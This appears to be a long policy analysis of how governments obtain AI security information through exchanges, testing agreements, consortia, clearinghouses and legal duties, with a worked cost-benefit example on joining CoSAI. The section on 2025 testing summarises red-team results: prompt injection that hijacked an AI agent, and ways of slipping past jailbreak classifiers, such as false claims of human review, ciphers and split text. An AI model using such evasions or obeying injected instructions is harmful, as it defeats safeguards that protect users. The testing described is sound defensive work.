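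The published figures are large, but they count signals and do not show how many websites Singapore blocked sooner or how much money its residents kept. PPC Land's *Singapore government joins global scam signal exchange* (2025) gave a total of more than 380 million signals, and Fintech News Singapore (2025) reported more than 400 million. SecurityBrief's *Global Signal Exchange unveils upgraded fraud platform* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Oxford Information Labs presented data on South-East Asian scams drawn from about 28 million signals, and that the exchange upgraded its search tools.

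A count of signals can be very misleading because every warning counts as one signal, however much money it saves. If a scam website takes $2,000 an hour from its victims, a warning that gets it blocked ten hours sooner saves $20,000, while a warning about a website that browsers already block saves nothing.

Goh (2025), a Singaporean minister, said in *Global Anti-Scam Summit Singapore* that the government was not yet satisfied with the outcomes of its work against scams. But this was the day after GovTech's announcement, so it can't be a judgement on the exchange.

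There is some evidence on independence, though. The month GovTech joined, Singapore's police ordered Meta to act against impersonation scams on Facebook or face a fine of up to S$1 million. Sharing data with Meta evidently didn't stop the government from threatening to fine the company. Singapore had a law that let it give such orders, and it didn't rely on the exchange for anything essential.

The exchange is a useful model for SAFE, the Open Secure AI Alliance's proposed incident-reporting system, because it shows that a government can take part in a mostly private network that handles live warnings. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange would be harder to open to governments, because a firm that reports a jailbreak exposes a weakness in its own product rather than someone else's scam website.

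An AI exchange would at least be easier to evaluate. Nobody at GovTech can read 400 million signals, so the agency would have to compare them automatically with its own lists to find which were new. A cyber agency might get only a few dozen jailbreak reports a year, so one employee could record which ones the agency already knew about, which it acted on, and how long that took.

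## Could a government get the same benefits without joining?

A government can get most of the same benefits without joining an industry consortium. Even as a member, it would have to deal with a model's developer to test the model before release. Agreements with individual developers have produced the best results so far, although a developer can withdraw from one and the US government can stop American firms from sharing models abroad. A government can also run its own consortium or clearinghouse, or require firms by law to provide information. Legal requirements work best for a government with a large market.

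### What testers found in 2025

A bilateral access agreement is a deal between one government body and one firm to allow model testing or information sharing. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements covered new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Britain's AISI also worked with both firms voluntarily. In September 2025 the firms described what the government testers had found.

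CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and does tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two software flaws but at first thought attackers couldn't use them because other protections blocked them. The testers then got past those protections by tricking the agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

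CAISI had early access to the product, but used that access to learn how the system worked and attacked the released version later. Real attackers may therefore have been able to exploit the flaws for a short time.

AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It started in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, so it had two or three months with some of these safeguards before the public met them. OpenAI gave AISI much more than an ordinary account:

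- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released
- versions of its models with some guardrails removed
- its internal policies on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse
- test accounts on which it had switched off certain protections, including automatic bans

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing its code and to others by retraining its misuse detectors. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, but only with sophisticated techniques. Its attempts also set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded.

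Both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists these findings:

| What the testers did | How Anthropic responded |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed the text | Patched the flaw |
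| Encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them | Redesigned the safeguards |
| Disguised requests with ciphers or swapped characters | Improved detection |
| Split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces | Improved its filters |
| Built software that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards |

No CoSAI workstream could have produced these results, because its discussions are public and nobody there shares a model with its guardrails removed. But the firms wrote both accounts and chose the examples. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI saw non-public tools and safeguard details, but refers readers to the companies' websites for the findings. Neither company described a serious flaw that it had failed to fix, and outsiders can't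 tell whether there were any.

The firms also benefited a lot, since government experts tested their products. The governments mainly gained knowledge. For example, CAISI learned that a software flaw that looks harmless by itself can become dangerous inside an AI agent, which should help it test other companies' agents. A cyber agency deciding which of its own servers to patch next week needs a different kind of help.

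### The agreements of 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards, staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

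The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At that rate, it would have spent about $17 million in the 20 months after its first agreements, or at most $420,000 per evaluation. That maximum is 13 times CoSAI's annual dues for a large agency, but the money paid for tests on models that CoSAI can't supply.

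CAISI's small budget suggests that a government doesn't need a budget as large as AISI's to get access, at least if the developers are based in its own country. But the small budget also limits what the centre can do with that access. By November CAISI still had no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

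The government can change the terms too. CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports but expected it to keep testing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. American agencies could therefore still use the results, but hospitals and foreign governments could no longer read them.

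Singapore's agreement with Microsoft, signed on 12 June, promises much less. It commits IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, and Microsoft to "explore ways to access" frontier models for testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026). They will also develop tests together, including of how safely models work in different languages, and share information about good practice. TechNode Global reports that they also plan to write a policy framework for trusted access to frontier models.

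Singapore's agreement with Microsoft is a memorandum of understanding, which usually creates no enforceable duties. Microsoft also can't promise access to another developer's restricted model. Singapore may get useful joint research from the agreement, but it isn't equivalent to what AISI had in 2025.

### A consortium that the government runs

The US government convenes the NIST AI Consortium. NIST founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and received more than 600 letters of interest. The consortium had more than 200 members by February 2024 and later more than 280, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*.

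Each member signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a contract that lets a federal laboratory share staff, equipment and research with an outside partner but not give it money. Organisations that can't legally sign one may join under a separate agreement if NIST approves. NIST's May 2026 invitation lists no membership fee, so staff time is probably the main cost. NIST offers places to technically capable organisations on a first-come, first-served basis.

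NIST has divided the consortium's work among six task groups:

- **Testing.** "Zero drafts", thorough early versions of standards for checking whether an AI system does what it should.
- **Risk annotation.** Tools for assessing an AI system's risks and effects.
- **Measurement.** A list of the most important gaps in evaluation science.
- **Language models for intelligence work.** Research with an intelligence agency, IARPA, on false information, leaks of sensitive data and attacks.
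- **Documentation.** Templates for describing datasets, models and tests.
- **Chemical and biological security.** Shared lessons about measuring these risks.

The zero drafts are the most interesting for a government that wants influence. NIST and its partners write the early text, then submit it to private standards groups, which finish it. Writing the first version could give a government more influence than casting a late vote at CoSAI. But the first members joined the consortium more than two years ago, and NIST's two descriptions of it mostly set out plans and name no finished standard that came from it.

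A government-led consortium can also change direction when the government does. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from its consortium's name and widened the scope to AI innovation and adoption, including promoting the use of American AI. It kept some of the earlier work and restarted the group on chemical and biological security. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

An agency in Ottawa or Seoul might not want to help promote American products, especially while it was trying to depend on them less. It could set up its own consortium, but it would have to give Google and OpenAI a reason to join.

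### GOLD EAGLE

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the Treasury to work with AI firms and critical infrastructure operators to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House launched it on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it, and firms take part voluntarily.

If 20 banks use AI to scan the same open-source library and each finds the same ten flaws, the volunteers who maintain it could receive 200 reports. GOLD EAGLE would collect the reports and use AI to remove duplicates and rank the rest, so the volunteers would get at most ten. It would pass the important ones to VINCE, a platform where finders, suppliers and coordinators agree on how to fix and disclose a flaw.

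Much of this system is old and well tested. According to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures since 1988 and has used VINCE since 2020. Removing duplicates should help overworked maintainers, though they would still have to write the patches.

Infrastructure companies and open-source groups report the flaws they find. In return, federal and private defenders are supposed to get prioritised information on threats and fixes, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. But two weeks after the launch, the government had not explained how companies should take part or how it would choose priorities and keep reports confidential.

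The last of these matters because a company that reports an unpatched flaw takes a risk. A 2015 law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, offers four protections to those who share threat information with the federal government:

- They get protection from some lawsuits.
- The public can't obtain the information through a freedom-of-information request.
- Sharing it doesn't break antitrust law.
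- The company doesn't lose legal privilege over it.

These protections come with conditions, and K&L Gates warns that a report sent through a university's platform might not qualify. The law also lapsed in September 2025, and Congress revived it through short extensions with further lapses between them. When GOLD EAGLE launched, the extension in force ran only to 30 September 2026. A company with an unpatched flaw to report now should first check whether the law is in force.

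The university institute that runs VINCE must be independent and free of conflicts of interest, which should reassure companies. But it must also fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A foreign supplier that remembers the weakened random-number standard may therefore hesitate to report a flaw before fixing it.

Executive Order 14409 also set up voluntary testing of models before release and ruled out compulsory licences for AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026). The White House finished the testing framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

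It makes sense to hide test questions, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but that doesn't explain hiding the start date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's most consequential outputs on trust in institutions, without verifiable evidence.

The administration's expertise has also drawn criticism. In October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and infrastructure operators. In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, Geller (2026) pointed out that CISA, the agency that normally works with those operators, was absent from the project. With CISA left out and CAISI short of leaders, the government may struggle to use what the firms tell it.

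Another country could copy GOLD EAGLE's design without any AI company's permission, since many countries already have a national team that handles reports of software flaws. The country would receive fewer reports than the United States, but some would concern software that only its own hospitals and ministries use.

### Legal duties and voluntary pledges

The European Union can demand information from AI developers. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets, or will meet, the computing threshold for the strictest rules. The Commission may therefore hear about a model that is still in training. It can also require documents from the developer. If these are not enough, or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties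 since August 2026.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the September accord between the White House and six AI companies relies on promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December.

| | EU AI Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| What firms do | Notify the Commission, supply documents, allow evaluations | By 31 December: form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January: set minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board review |
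| What the government can demand | Documents and access to the model, including its source code | Nothing under these five commitments |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Main gap | Models that a firm doesn't offer in the EU | No date by which the auditors must finish |

The accord may well improve safety inside the six companies, and it took effect much faster than a law would have. But it is a weak source of information for the government, because a company could meet every deadline without showing officials anything beyond its announced plan. By early November, the administration had not said how it would check that the companies were keeping their promises.

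The European powers are stronger but don't provide everything a cyber agency wants. The Commission can examine a model to check whether its developer is obeying the law, but it can't use that power to spend six months searching a tax authority's software for flaws with the model. It also probably has no power over a model that a firm keeps out of the European market, so a developer worried about the Commission could delay its European release.

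In June, before these powers took effect, Anthropic agreed to give ENISA access to Mythos. The access began the month after the powers took effect, but this timing doesn't show that the law secured it. The powers are too new for anyone to know how developers will respond to a formal demand.

### Warnings that went straight to Washington

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic directly told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

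This is probably the best recent example of a government learning something important early, and it didn't need a consortium. The firms had good reasons to tell their own government about a problem that could affect national security, but less reason to tell other governments. If they told only Washington, an allied agency using the same encryption would have had to wait for the Americans to pass the warning on.

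The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both firms to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The firms' statement announced no pause. The NSA might want the work kept quiet to protect American systems, to preserve a way into foreign ones, or both, and an ally can't easily tell which. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs.

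### Do small states have the bargaining power?

A small state usually can't make a large developer cooperate by threatening to fine it. Suppose a firm has $50 billion in annual revenue and earns $50 million of it in one small country. If that country copied the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, it could fine the firm $1.5 billion, or 30 years of local revenue. The firm would probably leave rather than accept the risk. If the same firm earned $10 billion in the EU, the fine would equal less than two months of its revenue there, so it would have a strong reason to stay and cooperate.

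Threats of smaller fines are more believable. Singapore threatened Meta with a fine of up to S$1 million over scams, and leaving the country to avoid a fine that size would make no sense. A small state could use modest penalties to get incident reports or basic documents from firms that already sell there. It would be much less likely to force a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

A government can get more of these benefits without joining if it offers something the firm wants. Testing in local languages is a good candidate, because a jailbreak that fails in English may work in Malay or Tamil, and a Californian company may have few engineers who would notice. Five good testers who speak the language could find flaws that the developer would miss. Such a team would cost far less than AISI, although it would need to keep up with new models.

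Singapore seems to be taking this approach. On 14 October, Anthropic agreed to hold technical exchanges with Singapore's government on evaluating models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). The agreement also covers incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). Anthropic opened an office in Singapore the same day, so it had its own reasons to want good relations with the government.

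Singapore has not published results like those from Britain and the United States, and few small countries can offer both a regional business centre and skilled testers. A poorer country with neither would probably gain more from reading CoSAI's free drafts and improving its own system for reporting flaws than from pursuing a memorandum with OpenAI.

The table compares CoSAI membership with these alternatives.

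| Route | What it yields | How early | Who controls the terms | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI membership | A vote and contacts; the drafts are free anyway | No earlier than the public | The sponsors, under OASIS rules | The government can leave and keep the documents |
| Bilateral agreement | Models, safeguard details, joint testing | Sometimes months before release | The firm and the government | Either side, or Washington if the firm is American |
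| Government-led consortium | Shared research and early drafts of standards | From the first draft | The government that runs it | That government; members can leave |
| Government clearinghouse | Reports of flaws, ranked by urgency | Often before a patch exists | The government that runs it | That government, or firms that stop reporting |
| Legal duty | Notifications, documents, evaluations | Sometimes during training | Lawmakers and regulators | Lawmakers; a firm can avoid it by leaving the market |
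| Voluntary pledge | Whatever the firms promise | When the firms choose | Mostly the firms | Any firm that signed |

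## What rules can protect a member government's independence?

US law lets officials join, vote in and chair private standards bodies. It deals fairly well with officials' financial conflicts of interest but does little about how working closely with industry can gradually distort their judgement, so agencies have to add most of that protection themselves. The easiest useful measure is probably to bar the people who negotiate a standard from deciding whether the government will use it.

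### What US officials may do

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless this would be unlawful or impractical. Agencies must also take part in such bodies when that serves the public interest and fits their mission and budget. *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the latest version listed in the Office of Management and Budget's *Circulars*, explains how to apply the law.

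An official who takes part at public expense needs their agency's authorisation. Once authorised, they may debate, vote at every stage and serve as chair on equal terms with everyone else, unless a law or the agency's policy forbids it. The agency may pay for membership, because in 2001 Congress exempted standards work from a law against paying membership fees.

The main limit on officials' leadership is that they should avoid "the practice or the appearance of undue influence". This rule seems aimed more at officials who pressure other members, as the NSA did with its random-number generator, than at firms that pressure officials.

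Taking part in a body does not count as endorsing its decisions. The Circular also advises agencies to tell the public which body they are working with, why it matters and where to find out more, for instance when they may later base a major regulation on the result. An agency can also adopt a standard it did not help write.

The rules favour the consortium's text in one respect. An agency must report its reasons to the budget office when it rejects a suitable consensus standard and uses a government-only one, but not when it accepts a mediocre consensus standard.

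These rules cover bodies that pass five tests: openness, balance, due process, a way to appeal, and consensus. CoSAI does well on four of them, since anyone can contribute and OASIS publishes its procedures and hears appeals. Its balance is more doubtful, because the Circular requires "no single interest dominating the decision-making" and technology firms hold most of CoSAI's sponsor seats, although they also compete with each other. The Frontier Model Forum would fail on openness because it admits only developers.

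### When an official sits on the board

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for officials to work on government matters in which they have a financial interest. It treats the financial interests of any organisation they serve as a director, officer, trustee or employee as their own. Without an exemption, an official on OASIS's board could break the law by helping to award OASIS a grant, even with no personal money at stake.

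The Office of Legal Counsel (1996), which interprets the law for the executive branch, advised the FBI that its staff could serve officially on outside boards only if a statute authorised it, the organisation released them from their legal duty to put its interests first, or they obtained a waiver.

Two years later the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 208 to Service by Executive Branch Employees* (1998) allowed officials to sit on a standards body's board if the board plays an integral role in setting standards, because Congress had told agencies to take an active part in such bodies. Officials still needed a waiver or a release to sit on a purely administrative board. They could chair a working committee as long as they were not employees of the organisation and had no legal duty to put its interests first.

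This distinction matters less now because the Office of Government Ethics' *Government Employees Serving in Official Capacity in Nonprofit Organizations* (2013) created a broader exemption for officials who serve non-profits as part of their government job.

A US official could therefore probably lead a CoSAI workstream or join its governing board, which approves specifications. Serving on the corporate board of OASIS would have been harder to justify in 1998, because that board sets strategy for the whole organisation. But OASIS is a non-profit, so the 2013 exemption should cover it.

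None of this covers an official's ties to CoSAI's sponsors. Section 208 would apply to an official who worked on a contract for NVIDIA while owning a lot of its shares or negotiating a job there. But it would not stop an official who had spent two years working on good terms with NVIDIA's engineers from deciding whether to include their preferred log format in a tender.

### How the European Union does it

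The EU keeps its officials further from the drafting. European Commission staff only observe in JTC 21, and the Commission judges the finished standard.

The EU can also use a consortium's work without joining. The EU's 2012 standardisation regulation lets the Commission approve a consortium's specification for use in public tenders if the consortium is non-profit, open and transparent, and makes decisions by consensus. In 2014 the Commission approved Universal Business Language, the consortium OASIS's format for documents such as electronic invoices.

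The American and European tests for a good process are quite similar, but they lead to different roles for officials. American officials help draft the text, so they can fix a bad definition while it is still easy to change, but they may then feel some loyalty to the result. Commission officials review the text after experts have drafted it, so they have less reason to defend it but may find a problem only after two years of work. A cyber agency could combine the two approaches by sending an engineer to help draft and having someone else make the final decision.

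### Matching safeguards to risks

The table lists eight safeguards and where a government or standards body has tried something similar.

| Safeguard | Risk it addresses | Main cost | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer status | Seeming to endorse the text | No vote | The Commission in JTC 21 |
| Separate staff for participation and enforcement | Negotiators judging their own work | Two sets of experts | AISI, which has no regulatory powers |
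| Published positions and meetings | Quiet concessions to firms | Officials can't give secret reasons | OASIS's public archives |
| Limits on gifts and later jobs | Favouring a future employer | Harder recruitment | US and EU ethics rules |
| Membership of rival consortia | Hearing only one group of firms | More staff time | NIST in MOSAIC, partly |
| Independent testing | Taking a developer's word | Staff, computing and access | AISI and CAISI |
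| Public money for civil society experts | Missing the public's interests | Pay and travel | EU standards funding |
| Review and exit dates | Staying out of habit | Influence lost on leaving | US reviews of standards cited in regulations |

The evidence that these safeguards work is thin and comes mostly from single cases.

**Observer status** works for the Commission because the Commission can refuse the finished standard. An agency without that power might find its observer largely ignored. It could observe in CoSAI for free because, under OASIS's rules, board meetings should be open to as many contributors as practical. The rules also allow a project's board to keep sponsors as non-voting members.

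**Separate staff** would help most with procurement. If an engineer spent a year getting a logging requirement into CoSAI's guidance, somebody else should decide whether the guidance is good enough for a tender. The engineer can still give written advice. But a small agency may have only two people who understand AI agents. If both work on CoSAI, whoever decides may just accept their advice, so the agency would need an outside reviewer.

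**Publishing an agency's positions** takes little effort and lets outsiders see when the agency drops an objection. But openness alone didn't stop the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator from becoming a standard, so publication works better if someone must reply to serious criticism by a deadline.

**Limits on gifts** mostly apply to individuals. American officials may generally accept gifts worth up to $20 at a time, and $50 a year from any one source. That rule applies to a lunch from Cisco, but not to six months of free model access for the whole agency. An agency could close this gap by publicly recording such offers and paying the normal price for anything it comes to rely on.

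**Limits on later jobs** also leave a gap. Former US officials are permanently barred from representing a company before the government on a specific contract or case they worked on. A general standard probably doesn't count as a specific contract or case, so a government engineer could help write CoSAI's guidance, join a sponsor the next month and start lobbying the government about it. A two-year ban on working for any sponsor would close that gap but would put off many of the people an agency needs. A six-month ban on lobbying their former team seems a more sensible start.

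**Joining rival consortia** protects a government's independence less than it appears to, because many of the same firms belong to several of them. Joining a group with different kinds of members would help more. In May 2026 NIST became a charter member of MOSAIC, which aims to reconcile competing guidance on AI security, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026). The other members include CoSAI, the training organisation SANS and two projects from OWASP, a software security non-profit. NIST can therefore compare CoSAI's definitions with those of other groups without sponsoring CoSAI. It is too early to judge MOSAIC's effect.

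**Paying civil society experts** has a mixed record. The EU funds groups that represent consumers, workers and the environment in standards work, yet few of the JTC 21 members that Corporate Europe Observatory identified came from civil society, though there might have been fewer without the money. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) drew on workshops about standards in five other fields, including banking and medical devices, and recommended that professional organisations set up access funds for AI standards. It would be better for such an organisation to choose the recipients than for the agency to do so, because an agency might pick experts who already agree with it.

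**Review dates** need to be much closer together than usual. The Office of Management and Budget suggests that agencies review the standards cited in their regulations every three to five years, which is too slow for AI because a model like Claude Mythos can change what attackers are able to do within months. An agency joining CoSAI could agree to leave after one year unless its engineers could name, say, two useful changes they had made to CoSAI's text.

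A sponsor can resign from CoSAI at any time, but some of its patent obligations continue. While it has a seat on the governing board, it promises not to enforce any patents that people need to use CoSAI's specifications. After it resigns, the promise still covers drafts that the board approved more than seven days before. A government that owns encryption patents should ask its lawyers before joining whether the promise would bind only the agency that joins or the whole state.

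### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA both helps write the classified tests for the voluntary testing of AI models and then decides which models are "covered frontier models". After the government's early access, developers release those models first to "trusted partners", but the order doesn't define who qualifies.

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a proposal to change both parts. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would do the testing. It would work as follows:

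1. The agencies named in the order write the classified tests.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a research centre.
3. The centre tests the model on isolated computers and keeps the full records.
4. It reports whether the model exceeds each threshold, falls short of it, or can't be classified.
5. The director of the NSA makes the final decision.

This should catch some honest mistakes. The centres depend for money on the Defense Department rather than on AI developers, but that department contains the NSA and spent much of 2026 fighting Anthropic in court. Anthropic might reasonably doubt that the centres would judge Claude fairly. The Federation concedes that the centres "are not perfectly insulated" but considers them a big improvement on having the NSA check its own work.

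The proposal cites FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for US agencies. Outside assessors test a service, and government officials decide whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP is a good precedent for separating testing from approval but a poor one for independent funding, because cloud companies normally pay their own assessors.

The Federation roughly estimates that the centres would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. If they did 15 to 30 evaluations a year, each would cost about $0.7–3.3 million after the first year. CAISI, the US testing centre, has spent at most $420,000 on each of its own evaluations. The Federation rejects CAISI for this job partly because its budget is so small, but some of the money needed for the centres might be enough to fix that.

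The reports would stay classified, so outsiders wouldn't know if the NSA overruled a centre. The NSA could at least publish the number of times it did so each year. An attacker would learn almost nothing from that number, and outsiders could see whether the independent testing was having any effect.

The second part of the proposal is much cheaper, at $2.5 million initially and less than $1 million a year afterwards. NIST would consult the public and then publish criteria for trusted partners. A partner would need a clear role in protecting critical infrastructure, security good enough to protect the model, and a log of how it used the model. Any commercial advantage it gained would have to match the public benefit. An applicant could be a developer's customer but could not be chosen for that reason.

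The test of public benefit would be hard to apply. A bank that finds 50 flaws in its own systems protects its customers but also gains an advantage over other banks, and NIST would have no obvious way to weigh the public benefit against the private one. But even a vague published rule would give a rejected hospital grounds to appeal. The US cyber agency CISA never published membership criteria for its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which began in 2021 with mostly large cloud and security firms. CISA's advisory committee later told it to make the criteria clearer.

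A foreign government could ask for similar criteria before joining an industry exchange. It would then know whether its hospitals could qualify, or whether it would be endorsing a group reserved for the largest firms.

### One agency's decision, worked through

Suppose a mid-sized country's cyber agency has 800 staff and wants CoSAI's guidance to require logs of what AI agents do. It will assign two full-time experts and must decide whether to contribute for free or become a general or premier sponsor. OASIS Open's *Join an Open Project* lists government agencies among possible sponsors, and this agency would probably pay $19,000 as a general sponsor.

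The other figures are assumptions. Each expert costs $160,000 a year, or $4,000 for each of 40 working weeks. The safeguards also take staff time:

- **Free participation: 5 weeks.** Lawyers check the contributor agreement, and the agency publishes its positions and reviews the work each year.
- **General sponsor: 15 weeks.** Lawyers also check the patent promise. The board member stays out of tenders that cite CoSAI, so a colleague has to learn the material.
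- **Premier sponsor: 20 weeks.** The agency also manages a second official's conflicts and checks the publicity. OASIS issues a dedicated press release for each premier sponsor, which is awkward for an agency that doesn't want to seem to endorse the firms.

Getting the requirement into the guidance would be worth $2 million to the country. Two experts contributing for free have a 20% chance of achieving this within a year. A vote on the governing board adds only one percentage point, because CoSAI has more than 40 partner organisations. The premier sponsor's seat on the technical steering committee adds another five points.

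| | Free participation | General sponsor | Premier sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues | $0 | $19,000 | $70,000 |
| Two experts | $320,000 | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| Safeguards | $20,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$340,000** | **$399,000** | **$470,000** |
| Drafts and tools | All | All | All |
| Formal power | None | Board vote | Board vote and steering committee seat |
| Chance of success | 20% | 21% | 26% |
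| Expected benefit | $400,000 | $420,000 | $520,000 |
| **Benefit minus cost** | **$60,000** | **$21,000** | **$50,000** |

Free participation ranks first by a narrow margin, and general sponsorship ranks last. Even if CoSAI waived the $19,000 in dues, general sponsorship would be worth only $40,000, because the safeguards cost more than the dues.

The choice between free and premier participation depends mostly on how much the requirement is worth. The premier seat is the better option if the requirement is worth more than about $2.2 million. At $3 million, for example, the seat is worth $310,000 and free participation is worth $260,000. Below $1.7 million, even free participation costs more than it brings in, and the agency should send fewer people or just read the drafts.

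The result would also change if the agency's ministry refused to release two experts for a body the agency hadn't formally joined. With only half of one expert's time, free participation would cost $100,000 and have perhaps a 5% chance of success, so it would just break even. The premier seat would then be the best of the three, although persuading the ministry to change its policy would be cheaper.

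These figures assume that the safeguards work perfectly. If sponsorship still carried a 1% annual chance of distorting a purchasing decision at a cost of $5 million, the value of each kind of membership would fall by another $50,000. The premier seat would then be worth nothing at the original $2 million, and would only match free participation at $3 million.

The agency could also seek one of the steering committee seats that CoSAI reserves for non-sponsors, which would require no dues. If it spent the same $80,000 on safeguards as a premier sponsor and had a 25% chance of success, the seat would be worth $100,000, more than any option in the table.
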